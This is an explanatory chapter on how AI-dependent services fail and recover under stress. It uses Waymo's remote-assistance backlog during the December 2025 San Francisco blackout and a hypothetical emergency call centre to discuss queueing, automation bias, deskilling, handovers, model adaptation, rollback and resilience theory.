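On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was new. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them.

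Waymo (2026) gave its timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, which the agency filed on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency management departments. The table combines both accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
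| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car so that other crews can get in |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation climb well above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. Staff call Waymo at 17:28 and 17:55, and the ambulance arrives 40 minutes late |
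| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for a second fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the crews. A dispatcher who calls Waymo about it is still on hold at 17:53 |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park or recall its cars |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between about 15:00 and 20:00, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were already busy, with 3,978 emergency calls that day against an average of 2,785. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo himself. SFMTA describes a similar episode in June 2025, when five calls to the hotline got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

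Waymo's filing on the blackout lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 23:00, so the average was nearly two stops per car. Accounts of the blackout often describe these stops as 1,500 stalled cars, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself.

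The other 4%, about 64 stops, ended with someone retrieving the car. That matches Waymo's statement to KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals. But city records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, and the city thinks even that is an undercount because its staff had more urgent things to do than write reports.

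SFMTA acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

Critics mostly blamed Waymo's planning. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. By Waymo's own timeline, it suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged. Tesla (2026), a competitor, told the regulator that its cars completed all their rides that day. Those cars use driver-assistance software, which requires a human driver, so they didn't depend on a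 shared pool of helpers. However, this arrangement keeps the expense of a driver in every car, which driverless taxis are meant to avoid.

### How the queue grows

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The agents respond to a car's queries with advice, which its software can use or reject. They don't drive the car.

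Waymo hasn't published how fast requests arrived during the blackout, so the rates here are invented. Suppose each agent handles one request a minute and 100 requests arrive every minute. If a is the number arriving per minute and c the number the agents can handle, then after t minutes:

backlog = (a − c) × t

wait for a new request = backlog / c

With a = 100 and c = 70, the backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 900 after half an hour. A car that sends a request at that point waits about 13 minutes. If requests then drop to 50 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute, so delays continue for another 45 minutes.

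The same 70 agents would be ample on an ordinary day. If each of the 3,000 cars needs help once an hour, 50 requests arrive in an average minute. When cars need help for unrelated reasons, their requests rarely cluster, and more than 70 would arrive in only about 0.3% of minutes. A company could reasonably conclude from a year of such data that it had staff to spare, but it couldn't use the data to predict the peak in a blackout, when hundreds of cars need help at the same time for the same reason. The company could employ 100 agents to cover that peak, but half of them would usually be idle, and a larger blackout would still overwhelm them.

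This arithmetic leaves out two effects. A waiting car doesn't send new requests, so a real backlog grows more slowly as it gets larger. If all 100 requests a minute came from 829 cars, the number of stopped cars would level off at about 250, and each stop would last about three and a half minutes. But stopped cars also block others, which pushes the number of requests back up. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor, points to pictures of Waymo cars blocking one another. Smith also suspects that companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

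Waymo's remote assistance workers aren't interchangeable. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only the company's Event Response Team, based in the United States, could move a stopped car. The cars that most needed moving therefore depended on a smaller group of workers.

The agents' distance from the city seems to have mattered less than the wait to reach them. About half work in the Philippines, and a San Francisco supervisor (a member of the city's legislature) asked how people there could assess an emergency in his city. Waymo's typical one-way signal delay is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from within the country, which is negligible compared with a wait of several minutes. Losing the connection is a bigger concern. Smith points out that if the blackout had taken down all wireless networks, the cars could have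 received no remote help.

The invented call centre could have the same problem with far fewer people. Suppose a dispatcher spends two minutes talking to each caller, and another two sorting the call if the model hasn't ranked it. With the model, 12 dispatchers can handle 360 calls an hour. Without it they can handle 180, but the flood brings 240. After an hour, 60 callers are waiting, and the next one waits 20 minutes. The county would need 16 dispatchers in any mode where people sort every call this way. If it can't find four more, it could replace the two-minute sorting with a 30-second, three-question check, which would let 12 dispatchers handle 288 calls an hour.

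### Fixes and new rules

Waymo's filing lists two changes that should shorten such a queue. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also admitted that it had handled its hotline badly and promised a line that would always be open during large events (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

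City officials wanted firmer commitments. Waymo couldn't tell the hearing how many staff it had added for surges, and it didn't commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages. In January it withheld the number of stalled cars from the regulator as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, though it released the number three weeks later. SFMTA asked the state to require joint exercises with the city and emergency plans that scale with fleet size.

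California passed a law in 2024 requiring driverless car companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the detailed rules in April. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message. First responders must also have access to a manual override. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

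Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Lurie wrote to the state's transport secretary that the manual overrides reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Waymo had fixed one cause of mass stoppages, but marking a region as blacked out doesn't help with crowds or flat batteries. The city needed a way to clear stopped cars regardless of the cause.

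California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September, which sets new emergency response requirements for driverless car companies, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Until then, companies had no duty to send anyone to a stranded car, as Conklin (2026) explained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* while the bill was pending. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state will also penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

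That penalty covers a gap in the 30-second rule, which limits the time to answer a call but not the time to move the car. Staffing is harder to regulate. A version of the Senate bill published by CalMatters required enough "communications capacity" for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This appears to refer to data links, and a company could have enough of those but too few people to answer calls.

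The federal government has mostly urged companies to act. In July, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, from the road safety regulator NHTSA, called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with first responders, and an NHTSA letter described "a clear pattern" of such cases. Pho (2026) reports in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that a San Francisco-area congressman proposed federal standards the same month.

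In August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and much of southern California (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). The following month it published a proposal, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), that covers exemptions, permits and airports but not the disaster planning that San Francisco had asked it to put first. The DMV has since barred Waymo from the state's freeways, but it did so because of incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

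### Too little time to understand

Even when somebody is free to help, they need time to work out what is happening. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over from an automatic system during a fault does not get that time, even though the plant is behaving abnormally.

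In driving experiments, the time people need to take back control varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over from an automated car when nothing was wrong. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A system designed around the typical driver would give the slowest drivers far too little time, and a driver who is holding the wheel again may not yet understand the traffic.

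According to SFMTA, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stopped driverless car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker or microphone system. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, the firefighters may get permission to drive it themselves. Each attempt takes time, and they can't tell at the start which one will work.

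The call centre can shorten this stage by sending the dispatcher a summary with each call the model declines. It should give the caller's own words, the location and how old that location is, and the reason for the handover. Suppose reading the summary takes 15 seconds and questioning the caller again takes 90. If the model declines 60 calls an hour, the summary saves 75 minutes of dispatchers' time each hour, which is more than one full-time person's work. A summary written by the same model could repeat its misunderstanding, so the caller's words should come first.

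Some handovers will get no response in time, so the designer has to decide what the system does then. Waymo's cars waited by default, often in the road. Smith argues that a system may not deserve to be classed as highly automated if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. It would be better for the car to pull out of traffic before it requests help. At the call centre, a call that nobody has sorted could move up a group every few minutes. A missed handover would then give the dispatchers some extra work but wouldn't leave the caller at the bottom of the list.

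### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that people lose skills they don't use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may be clumsy when it fails. Such systems tend to fail in unusual conditions, which call for more skill than ordinary work. She added that the first generation of operators could rely on skills learned by running plants manually, but their successors would not have those skills. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

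There is now some evidence of this with modern AI. Budzyń and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

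A fall of six percentage points within months is large, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The study is better evidence that skills can fade than of how fast they fade.

The invented county's plans assume that its dispatchers flag 75% of life-threatening calls unaided. If that figure dates from before the assistant arrived, the true share might now be lower. A fall to 69% would mean nearly nine more missed calls in a six-hour outage during the flood. The county wouldn't see the decline in its monthly figures, because the assistant makes up for the lost skill while it is running.

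### Advice under pressure

A system that cannot cope often keeps giving advice that may be wrong, and a hurried person has to decide whether to follow it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Training in AI evidently doesn't remove the problem, but because every doctor had been trained, the trial can't show whether training reduces it.

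Time pressure may affect the severity of people's mistakes more than their frequency. Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases experts abandoned a correct assessment after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it did seem to make them more severe, because people relied more on the wrong advice. With 28 participants, the finding on severity is tentative.

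People can also make too little use of good advice. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg et al., 2021) reports a trial in Copenhagen of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. When the software detected a possible arrest, it alerted the dispatcher in a random half of cases. Dispatchers who got the alert recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests, and those who didn't recognised 90.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet across all calls, the software on its own detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers without alerts recognised 77.5%.

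One likely reason is that most of the alerts were false, so dispatchers had grounds to discount them. Another is that dispatchers had already spotted most of the arrests the software could detect. Either way, the county has to test the dispatchers and the model together, at the pace of a busy night.

Specific warnings may keep people from trusting a system blindly or distrusting everything it produces. A dispatcher who reads "The model has been missing trapped callers since 19:00" knows which rankings to doubt and can still follow the rest. Advice-only mode also protects her judgement, but it requires time for sorting that she may not have during a flood.

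### Designing the handover

The easiest way to shorten a queue is to keep identical questions out of it. The table compares four responses to the hypothetical surge of 100 requests a minute, with 70 agents on duty at the start.

| Response | Requests waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 900 | 13 minutes |
| Another 20 agents start after 15 minutes | 600 | 7 minutes |
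| After 15 minutes, one instruction to the whole fleet prevents 60% of new requests | None | None |
| From the start, each answer serves five cars at the same junction | None | None |

Batching works when several cars' questions have the same answer. A resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his home, and one agent could have confirmed for all five that the signal was dead. An agent can't batch a question about whether a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, because the answer is different for each car and each second. The software therefore has to separate the lasting part of a question from the momentary part. Dispatchers can do the same with 30 calls about one flooded street, as long as somebody still asks each caller whether anyone is hurt.

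A fleet-wide instruction saves more work but also spreads mistakes. If an operator wrongly declares an area blacked out, every car there may treat working traffic lights as dead. Such an instruction should cover only a stated area and lapse after a set time, perhaps 30 minutes, unless somebody renews it. It also needs to come quickly. In the invented surge, 150 requests are waiting after five minutes and 450 after 15, so an alert like Waymo's new one should go to someone with the authority to act on it at once. That person should also be able to stop sending out more cars before the queue becomes unmanageable.

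The remaining requests need an order of priority. Suppose 10 of the 100 requests each minute come from cars blocking an emergency vehicle or a junction. If the agents take these first, they can answer them almost immediately, and after half an hour everyone else's wait is 15 minutes instead of 13.

Staff also have to rehearse the manual work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. The call centre could take a gentler approach by hiding the model's ranking on one call in 20 until the dispatcher has sorted it. The model's flag would then appear as usual, so callers would lose little. At two minutes a call, this would take about two and a half hours of staff time a day. Over a year it would cover some 1,300 life-threatening calls, enough to measure the share that dispatchers identify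 unaided to within about two percentage points and to notice if it was falling.

Practice on quiet days doesn't prepare staff for a crisis in which the software presents wrong answers as certain. In *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?*, Scopelliti advises organisations to rehearse losing an AI system and also the harder case, in which the system still has its permissions and keeps running but produces wrong results. In the second exercise, staff have to notice the fault and take back authority before they can start the manual work.

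Finally, emergency services need a line that a surge in other requests can't block. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the first responder hotline. Separate staff would not have cost much. If the 31 calls that evening had arrived at random and taken two minutes each, one dedicated person would have been on the phone for about a fifth of the five hours. With two people, only about one caller in 50 would have found both busy. An earthquake would bring many more calls, so the company would need trained reserves for that line too. Whoever answers must be able to move the car or release it to the firefighter standing next to it. If they can only pass on a message, the emergency crew will still have to wait for someone else to act.

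## Recovering and adapting after the disruption

Dispatchers can do the extra sorting for a few hours, but eventually the county has to bring the hypothetical assistant back into full use. Sometimes the county only has to wait for the old conditions to return. If they don't, someone has to adapt the model to the new conditions or change its task.

### Which kind of recovery

Once engineers repair the link to the model's host, the old model can resume its old job because the calls are the same as before. The "water in the cellar" case requires changing the model, because the job is the same but the model now does it badly. If the county decides to send boats first to people who can't reach an upper floor, it has to redefine the model's task, even if the model still does the old one perfectly.

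*Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems* (Bennis, 2025) uses "elasticity" for a return to an earlier stable state and "plasticity" for restructuring. Changing the model and redefining the task both count as plasticity, but different people have to decide on them. Engineers can judge whether a model is accurate, while only officials can redefine the task, for example by changing who gets the boats.

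Two small tests usually show what has gone wrong. In the first, staff run the model on stored calls from ordinary days, for which they know the right answers. In the second, an experienced dispatcher sorts a sample of tonight's calls by the county's written definition of urgency, and staff compare her answers with the model's.

| Stored calls | Tonight's calls | Likely problem | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
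| Model does badly | Model does badly | A fault in the software | Repair it and resume |
| Model does well | Model does badly | The calls have changed | Change the model |
| Model does well | Model does well, but dispatchers keep overruling it | Priorities have changed | Redefine the task |

A broken location feed would also produce the result in the middle row, because the stored calls include their own locations and don't depend on the feed. Engineers should therefore check the feeds before they blame the model.

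Apparent recovery also needs checking, because a change in a map's error rates can look like repair. Microsoft's AI for Good lab mapped building damage in Toamasina, Madagascar, after Cyclone Gezani in February 2026, and again six weeks later. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a report on the lab's mapping platform, found that many buildings marked as damaged on the first map looked undamaged on the second. Owners may have repaired some of them, but the two maps also had different error rates. In validation samples, the February map identified 97% of damaged buildings, and 79% of the buildings it marked as damaged actually were. The March figures were 83% and 87%. With those error rates, the March map would have shown roughly a fifth fewer damaged buildings even if nobody had repaired anything.

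### Retraining and fine-tuning

The slowest way to change a model is to retrain it from scratch on old and new data. The county would have to collect flood calls, wait for confirmed outcomes, label the calls, train the model and repeat all the tests. That would probably take weeks or months, so retraining would help only with the next flood.

Fine-tuning is faster because it starts from a trained model and adjusts it on a small number of new cases. Robinson, Nsutezo and colleagues did this after a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi (*Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, 2023). They labelled 153 examples on a satellite image taken the next day, fine-tuned a model on them and scored 1,347 buildings, all in under two hours. When the American Red Cross later surveyed the town on foot, it found major damage or worse in 86% of the buildings the model had marked as damaged. The model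 had marked 80% of all the buildings with that level of damage.

HASTE also offers a quicker method. A large pretrained vision model turns each building's image into a list of numbers, an analyst clicks on a few buildings to label them, and a simple classifier retrains in seconds. On a benchmark of past disasters, this method reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 with 10% of the labels, while a conventional network trained on all the labels reached 0.88.

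The lab has supported 31 disaster responses since 2023 with HASTE and its predecessors. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the lab's maps identified between 76% and 96% of the damaged buildings in three validation samples. Cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in the Black River area, and the map marked those as unknown. The validation labels came from people looking at the same kind of overhead images, so they omit any damage that such images don't show. An outside study checked the lab's 2023 maps of Türkiye against conditions on the ground and found that they identified only 43% of damaged health facilities. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues think one reason is that the method doesn't count rubble outside a building's outline.

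For the invented call centre, labels would be the bottleneck. About 150 flood calls arrive in under 40 minutes, but one dispatcher spending two minutes on each would need five hours to label them. Only about 15 of the calls would be life-threatening.

### What needed adapting after two hurricanes

During the response to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida in 2024, a research team used a model to assess building damage from drone images. The team had trained it on 17,624 labelled buildings from six earlier disasters (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025, *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*). On four disasters that weren't in its training data, the model scored 0.554 on macro F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each damage level equal weight, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. In the field, it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and the researchers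 inspected every result before sending it to emergency managers.

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning...* that most of the trouble came from outside the model. Because connections were poor, the field team shrank the images of one beach community before sending them. The researchers withheld the model's results on these images because they judged them invalid. When they later ran the model on the full-size images, 82.6% of the buildings got a different label. Misaligned building outlines changed 39.1% of labels, until people moved the outlines by hand.

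Images typically took about a day to reach the model, and faster fine-tuning could not have shortened that delay. The format of the results also caused problems. During Debby, the only mapping specialist at an emergency operations centre was soon overloaded, and other staff struggled with the map files. For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. These fixes did not change the model, so a county that planned only for retraining would have missed them.

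### Thresholds and instructions

Changing a threshold takes seconds once somebody has worked out the new value. In the invented flood, the share of calls that are life-threatening doubles from 5% to 10%, so a borderline call is more likely to be serious. Suppose the model's urgency scores follow two bell curves, one for life-threatening calls and one for the rest, and the usual threshold misses 5% of life-threatening calls and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Lowering the threshold to suit the new share cuts the miss rate to 3.1% but raises false flags from about 11 an hour to 17. The total number of flags stays below the county's limit of 50.

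Users' behaviour also affects where the threshold should be. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) describes a model for detecting blocked roads, used for the same two hurricanes. The paper reports that staff checked signs of damage immediately but largely ignored labels marking a road as clear. They could tolerate false alarms much better than misses.

Changing the threshold can't correct a wrong ranking. If the model scores trapped callers lower than callers with sprained ankles, any threshold low enough to flag the trapped callers will also flag those with sprained ankles.

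With a language model, staff can instead change its instructions, or the documents that the software retrieves and attaches to each call. For example, they could add one sentence to explain that water in a cellar on certain streets may mean a trapped person. This takes minutes and doesn't change the model's parameters. It also works well when the task has been redefined, because officials can describe the new priority in words. But the model may apply the sentence too widely and flag burst pipes across the county, and a list of flooded streets soon goes out of date. Staff should test new wording on stored calls first and give it an expiry time.

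### Test-time adaptation

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself on incoming data without any labels, and so without waiting for people. A well-known version comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It changes an image classifier so that its predictions become more certain:

1. The software collects a batch of new inputs. Inside the network, it rescales the signals by the average and spread of this batch instead of those of the training data.
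2. The network gives each possible answer a probability, p.
3. The software calculates the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p ln p, and averages it over the batch. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and highest when every answer has an equal share.
4. The software finds small changes to the network's scale and shift settings, which make up less than 1% of its parameters, that would lower the average entropy. It then makes those changes.
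5. The next batch goes through the changed network, and the cycle repeats.

The method works because confident predictions tend to be right more often, and because noise and blur raise entropy. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. Suppose a model gives the three urgency groups probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, an entropy of 0.90. An adjustment that changes these to 90%, 7% and 3% cuts the entropy to 0.39. If the 30% group was correct, the model is now more confident in a wrong answer. It will probably favor the same wrong group when a similar call comes in, and the adjustment after that call can strengthen the error again.

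A model could reach zero entropy by placing every call in the same group with complete confidence. Tent makes this less likely by adjusting settings that all the inputs in a batch share. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can accumulate during this kind of adaptation and cites evidence that adapting on highly uncertain inputs can hurt performance.

The county couldn't use Tent on its language model, because the outside host controls the model's parameters. It might be able to use a similar method on the speech software that runs on its own computers.

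### When adaptation helps and when it harms

In the original tests, Tent cut the error rate on ImageNet-C, the set of distorted photographs, to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the rescaling step alone. But on a harder shift, where a model trained on handwritten digits had to read digits in photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, looked for such failures systematically. They tested Tent and two related methods on small images with 15 kinds of distortion, each at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 conditions.

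| Severity | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy with Tent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 (most severe) | 56.5% | 81.4% |

Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, but each method reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. Most of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original model was already right at least 90% of the time. Accuracy didn't collapse during a run of 256 batches without a reset.

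The main tests used batches of 200 images. The invented call centre would need 50 minutes to collect 200 calls during the flood, and more than three hours on an ordinary day. The images were also spread evenly over ten categories, while most emergency calls are not life-threatening, and calls come in clusters from the same street.

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, show mathematically why small changes and small batches are a problem. In their simplest model, a threshold at zero separates two equally common classes. One has its centre at −μ and the other at +μ, and both have a standard deviation of σ. All the incoming values then shift by the same amount. Moving the threshold to the average of a batch of n inputs corrects for the shift, but the average of a small batch is itself inaccurate. For large batches, moving the threshold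 helps only if the shift is larger than about:

√(μ² + σ²) / √n

If μ is 2 and σ is 1, the shift must exceed about 0.45 with 25 inputs, or 0.22 with 100.

They also prove that this correction moves the threshold in the wrong direction when only the frequency of each class has changed. If a flood brings more life-threatening calls, the average urgency score rises, and the software raises the threshold when it should lower it. In the bell-curve example above, the miss rate would rise from 5% to 6.9% instead of falling to 3.1%.

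No software can identify which kind of change has happened from the average score alone. Experiments on real images found a similar limit. Reordering the same images could change which of five options worked best, and one of those options was to leave the model alone.

Adaptation also takes time. *Tempora* (2026), a framework for testing these methods under time limits, identifies cases in which the extra computing causes missed batches or late predictions that outweigh the gain in accuracy. Overall, the evidence supports test-time adaptation for severe noise or blur, when inputs are plentiful and a short delay does little harm. It gives the county no reason to let the assistant change how it rates urgency during a flood.

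### Keeping a way back

Before any emergency change, the county should save a frozen copy of the model along with its thresholds, instructions and documents. If staff restored the old model but kept the new thresholds, they would be running an untested combination. Some adaptation methods partly restore the original model automatically. Guha Majumdar and Saha describe two, CoTTA, which keeps resetting randomly chosen parameters to their original values, and SAR, which triggers a recovery step when it detects signs of collapse.

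If time allows, the changed model should first run silently beside the old one. Staff need to review only the calls on which the two disagree, since the others don't help determine which is better. In the invented flood, 20 disagreements an hour would take one dispatcher 40 minutes to review. Suppose that in two hours the new model flags six life-threatening calls that the old one missed, and misses one that the old one flagged. If the models were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the new one would occur about 6% of the time. That may be enough evidence to switch during a flood, when waiting also leads to deaths, but on a calm day the county has time to collect more.

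Developers can also limit how far a model may change. EATA, for example, skips inputs that are too uncertain or too similar to earlier ones, and penalises changes to important parameters. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, its accuracy differed from that of the rescaling step alone by an average of only 0.09 points, so the limits seem to have prevented most of the adaptation. Setting minimum results for the changed model may be more useful. The county could require any changed model to flag at least 94% of the life-threatening calls in the stored ordinary set, and to meet the existing minimum for each language group.

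A model that learns from its own results can create a feedback loop. Suppose 100 callers report water in the cellar and 40 of them are trapped, but the model flags only 10 of the 40. Crews confirm those 10. If the records count the other 30 as harmless because no crew went, retraining will teach the model that 10% of such calls are dangerous, not 40%, and it will flag even fewer of them.

Article 15 of the AI Act addresses this risk for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. Test-time adaptation seems to count as continued learning, but it is less clear whether a single emergency fine-tuning does. In either case, the county can weaken the loop by following up a random sample of low-ranked calls and by treating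 unknown outcomes as unknown.

### Returning to full service

A quiet half-hour is weak evidence that the trouble is over. Before the assistant returns to full service, the county could require that:

- engineers have found the cause and removed it, or have changed the model to cope with it;
- the feeds and the link to the host have been stable for a set time;
- the model passes on both recent calls and stored ordinary ones;
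- dispatchers have re-sorted any waiting calls that the faulty model ranked;
- the reduced mode is ready to take over again;
- a named supervisor approves the return.

The test on recent calls needs a pass mark, such as missing no more than six of 60 confirmed life-threatening calls. A model that is back to flagging 95% of these calls would pass 97% of the time, while one still flagging only 80% would pass 3% of the time. During the flood, 60 such calls arrive in two and a half hours, compared with 20 hours on an ordinary day, and confirming them takes additional time. A county that waits for the water to fall before testing will therefore need longer to collect enough calls.

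Parts of the service can return before the rest. The Jamaican damage maps were useful for buildings the satellite could see, while those under cloud stayed marked as unknown. The assistant could likewise resume sorting medical calls while dispatchers continue to handle every call about water.

Recovery isn't complete until somebody has undone the emergency changes. For example, a week after a flood, most reports of "water in the cellar" will be about burst pipes again, and instructions written for the flood will cause false alarms.

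### The theory of graceful extensibility

All these methods rely on test calls, frozen copies and spare modes that people set aside in advance. Woods's theory of graceful extensibility addresses situations that such preparations don't fit. Graceful extensibility is his term for a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it to its limits. He published the theory in 2018 as ten "proto-theorems" that follow from two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change never stops.

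The theory describes a network of units, each of which can adapt to some extent. A unit could be a person, a team, a program or a whole organisation. What it has left for responding to new demands is its capacity for manoeuvre, and it is saturated when none remains. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, divide the ten statements into three groups:

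- **Saturation.** Every unit has limits, events will exceed them, and each unit therefore needs some way to extend its capacity as it gets close.
- **Networks.** No unit can extend itself far enough alone. Its neighbours can add to its capacity or reduce it, and pressure on one unit changes how others behave.
- **Limited views.** A unit works differently near saturation than it does far from it. It sees events from only one position, and its estimate of its own capacity is usually wrong, so it has to keep correcting that estimate.

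The invented call centre can calculate its capacity for manoeuvre. With the model down and the 30-second check in use, its 12 dispatchers can handle 288 calls an hour. At 240 calls an hour, they have room for 48 more. If demand grows by 40 calls an hour every hour, they will reach their limit in 72 minutes. If reserve staff need an hour to arrive, the centre must call them in within 12 minutes, while the queue is still empty.

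Woods names three ways systems lose this ability. They can respond too slowly to keep pace with events, as the centre would if it called the reserves only once a queue had formed. Groups can work at cross-purposes, for example if the fire and ambulance services both claim the same boats. People can also stick to an approach despite evidence that it has stopped working.

Moerman and colleagues compared the theory with the history of the Fyra V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered service on 9 December 2012, and the operators withdrew the whole fleet on 17 January 2013 after repeated faults, including one in which ice caused a train to lose a base plate. The operators had cancelled the existing service when the new one started and had no adequate fallback. They also had little chance to spot problems early, because the contract left design and construction to the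 manufacturer.

Most of the patterns the theory predicts appeared in the record, but this is weak support. The researchers chose one project they already knew had failed, and many of the theory's statements are so general that almost any failure would fit them. They counted one pattern as a match while noting that it reflected traditional risk management rather than the theory's idea of saturation. Nobody in the project seems to have used the concept of capacity for manoeuvre, so the case can't show whether tracking it would have helped. The theory is more useful as a list of questions for planners than as a way to predict which systems will fail.

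### What software can do and what stays with the organisation

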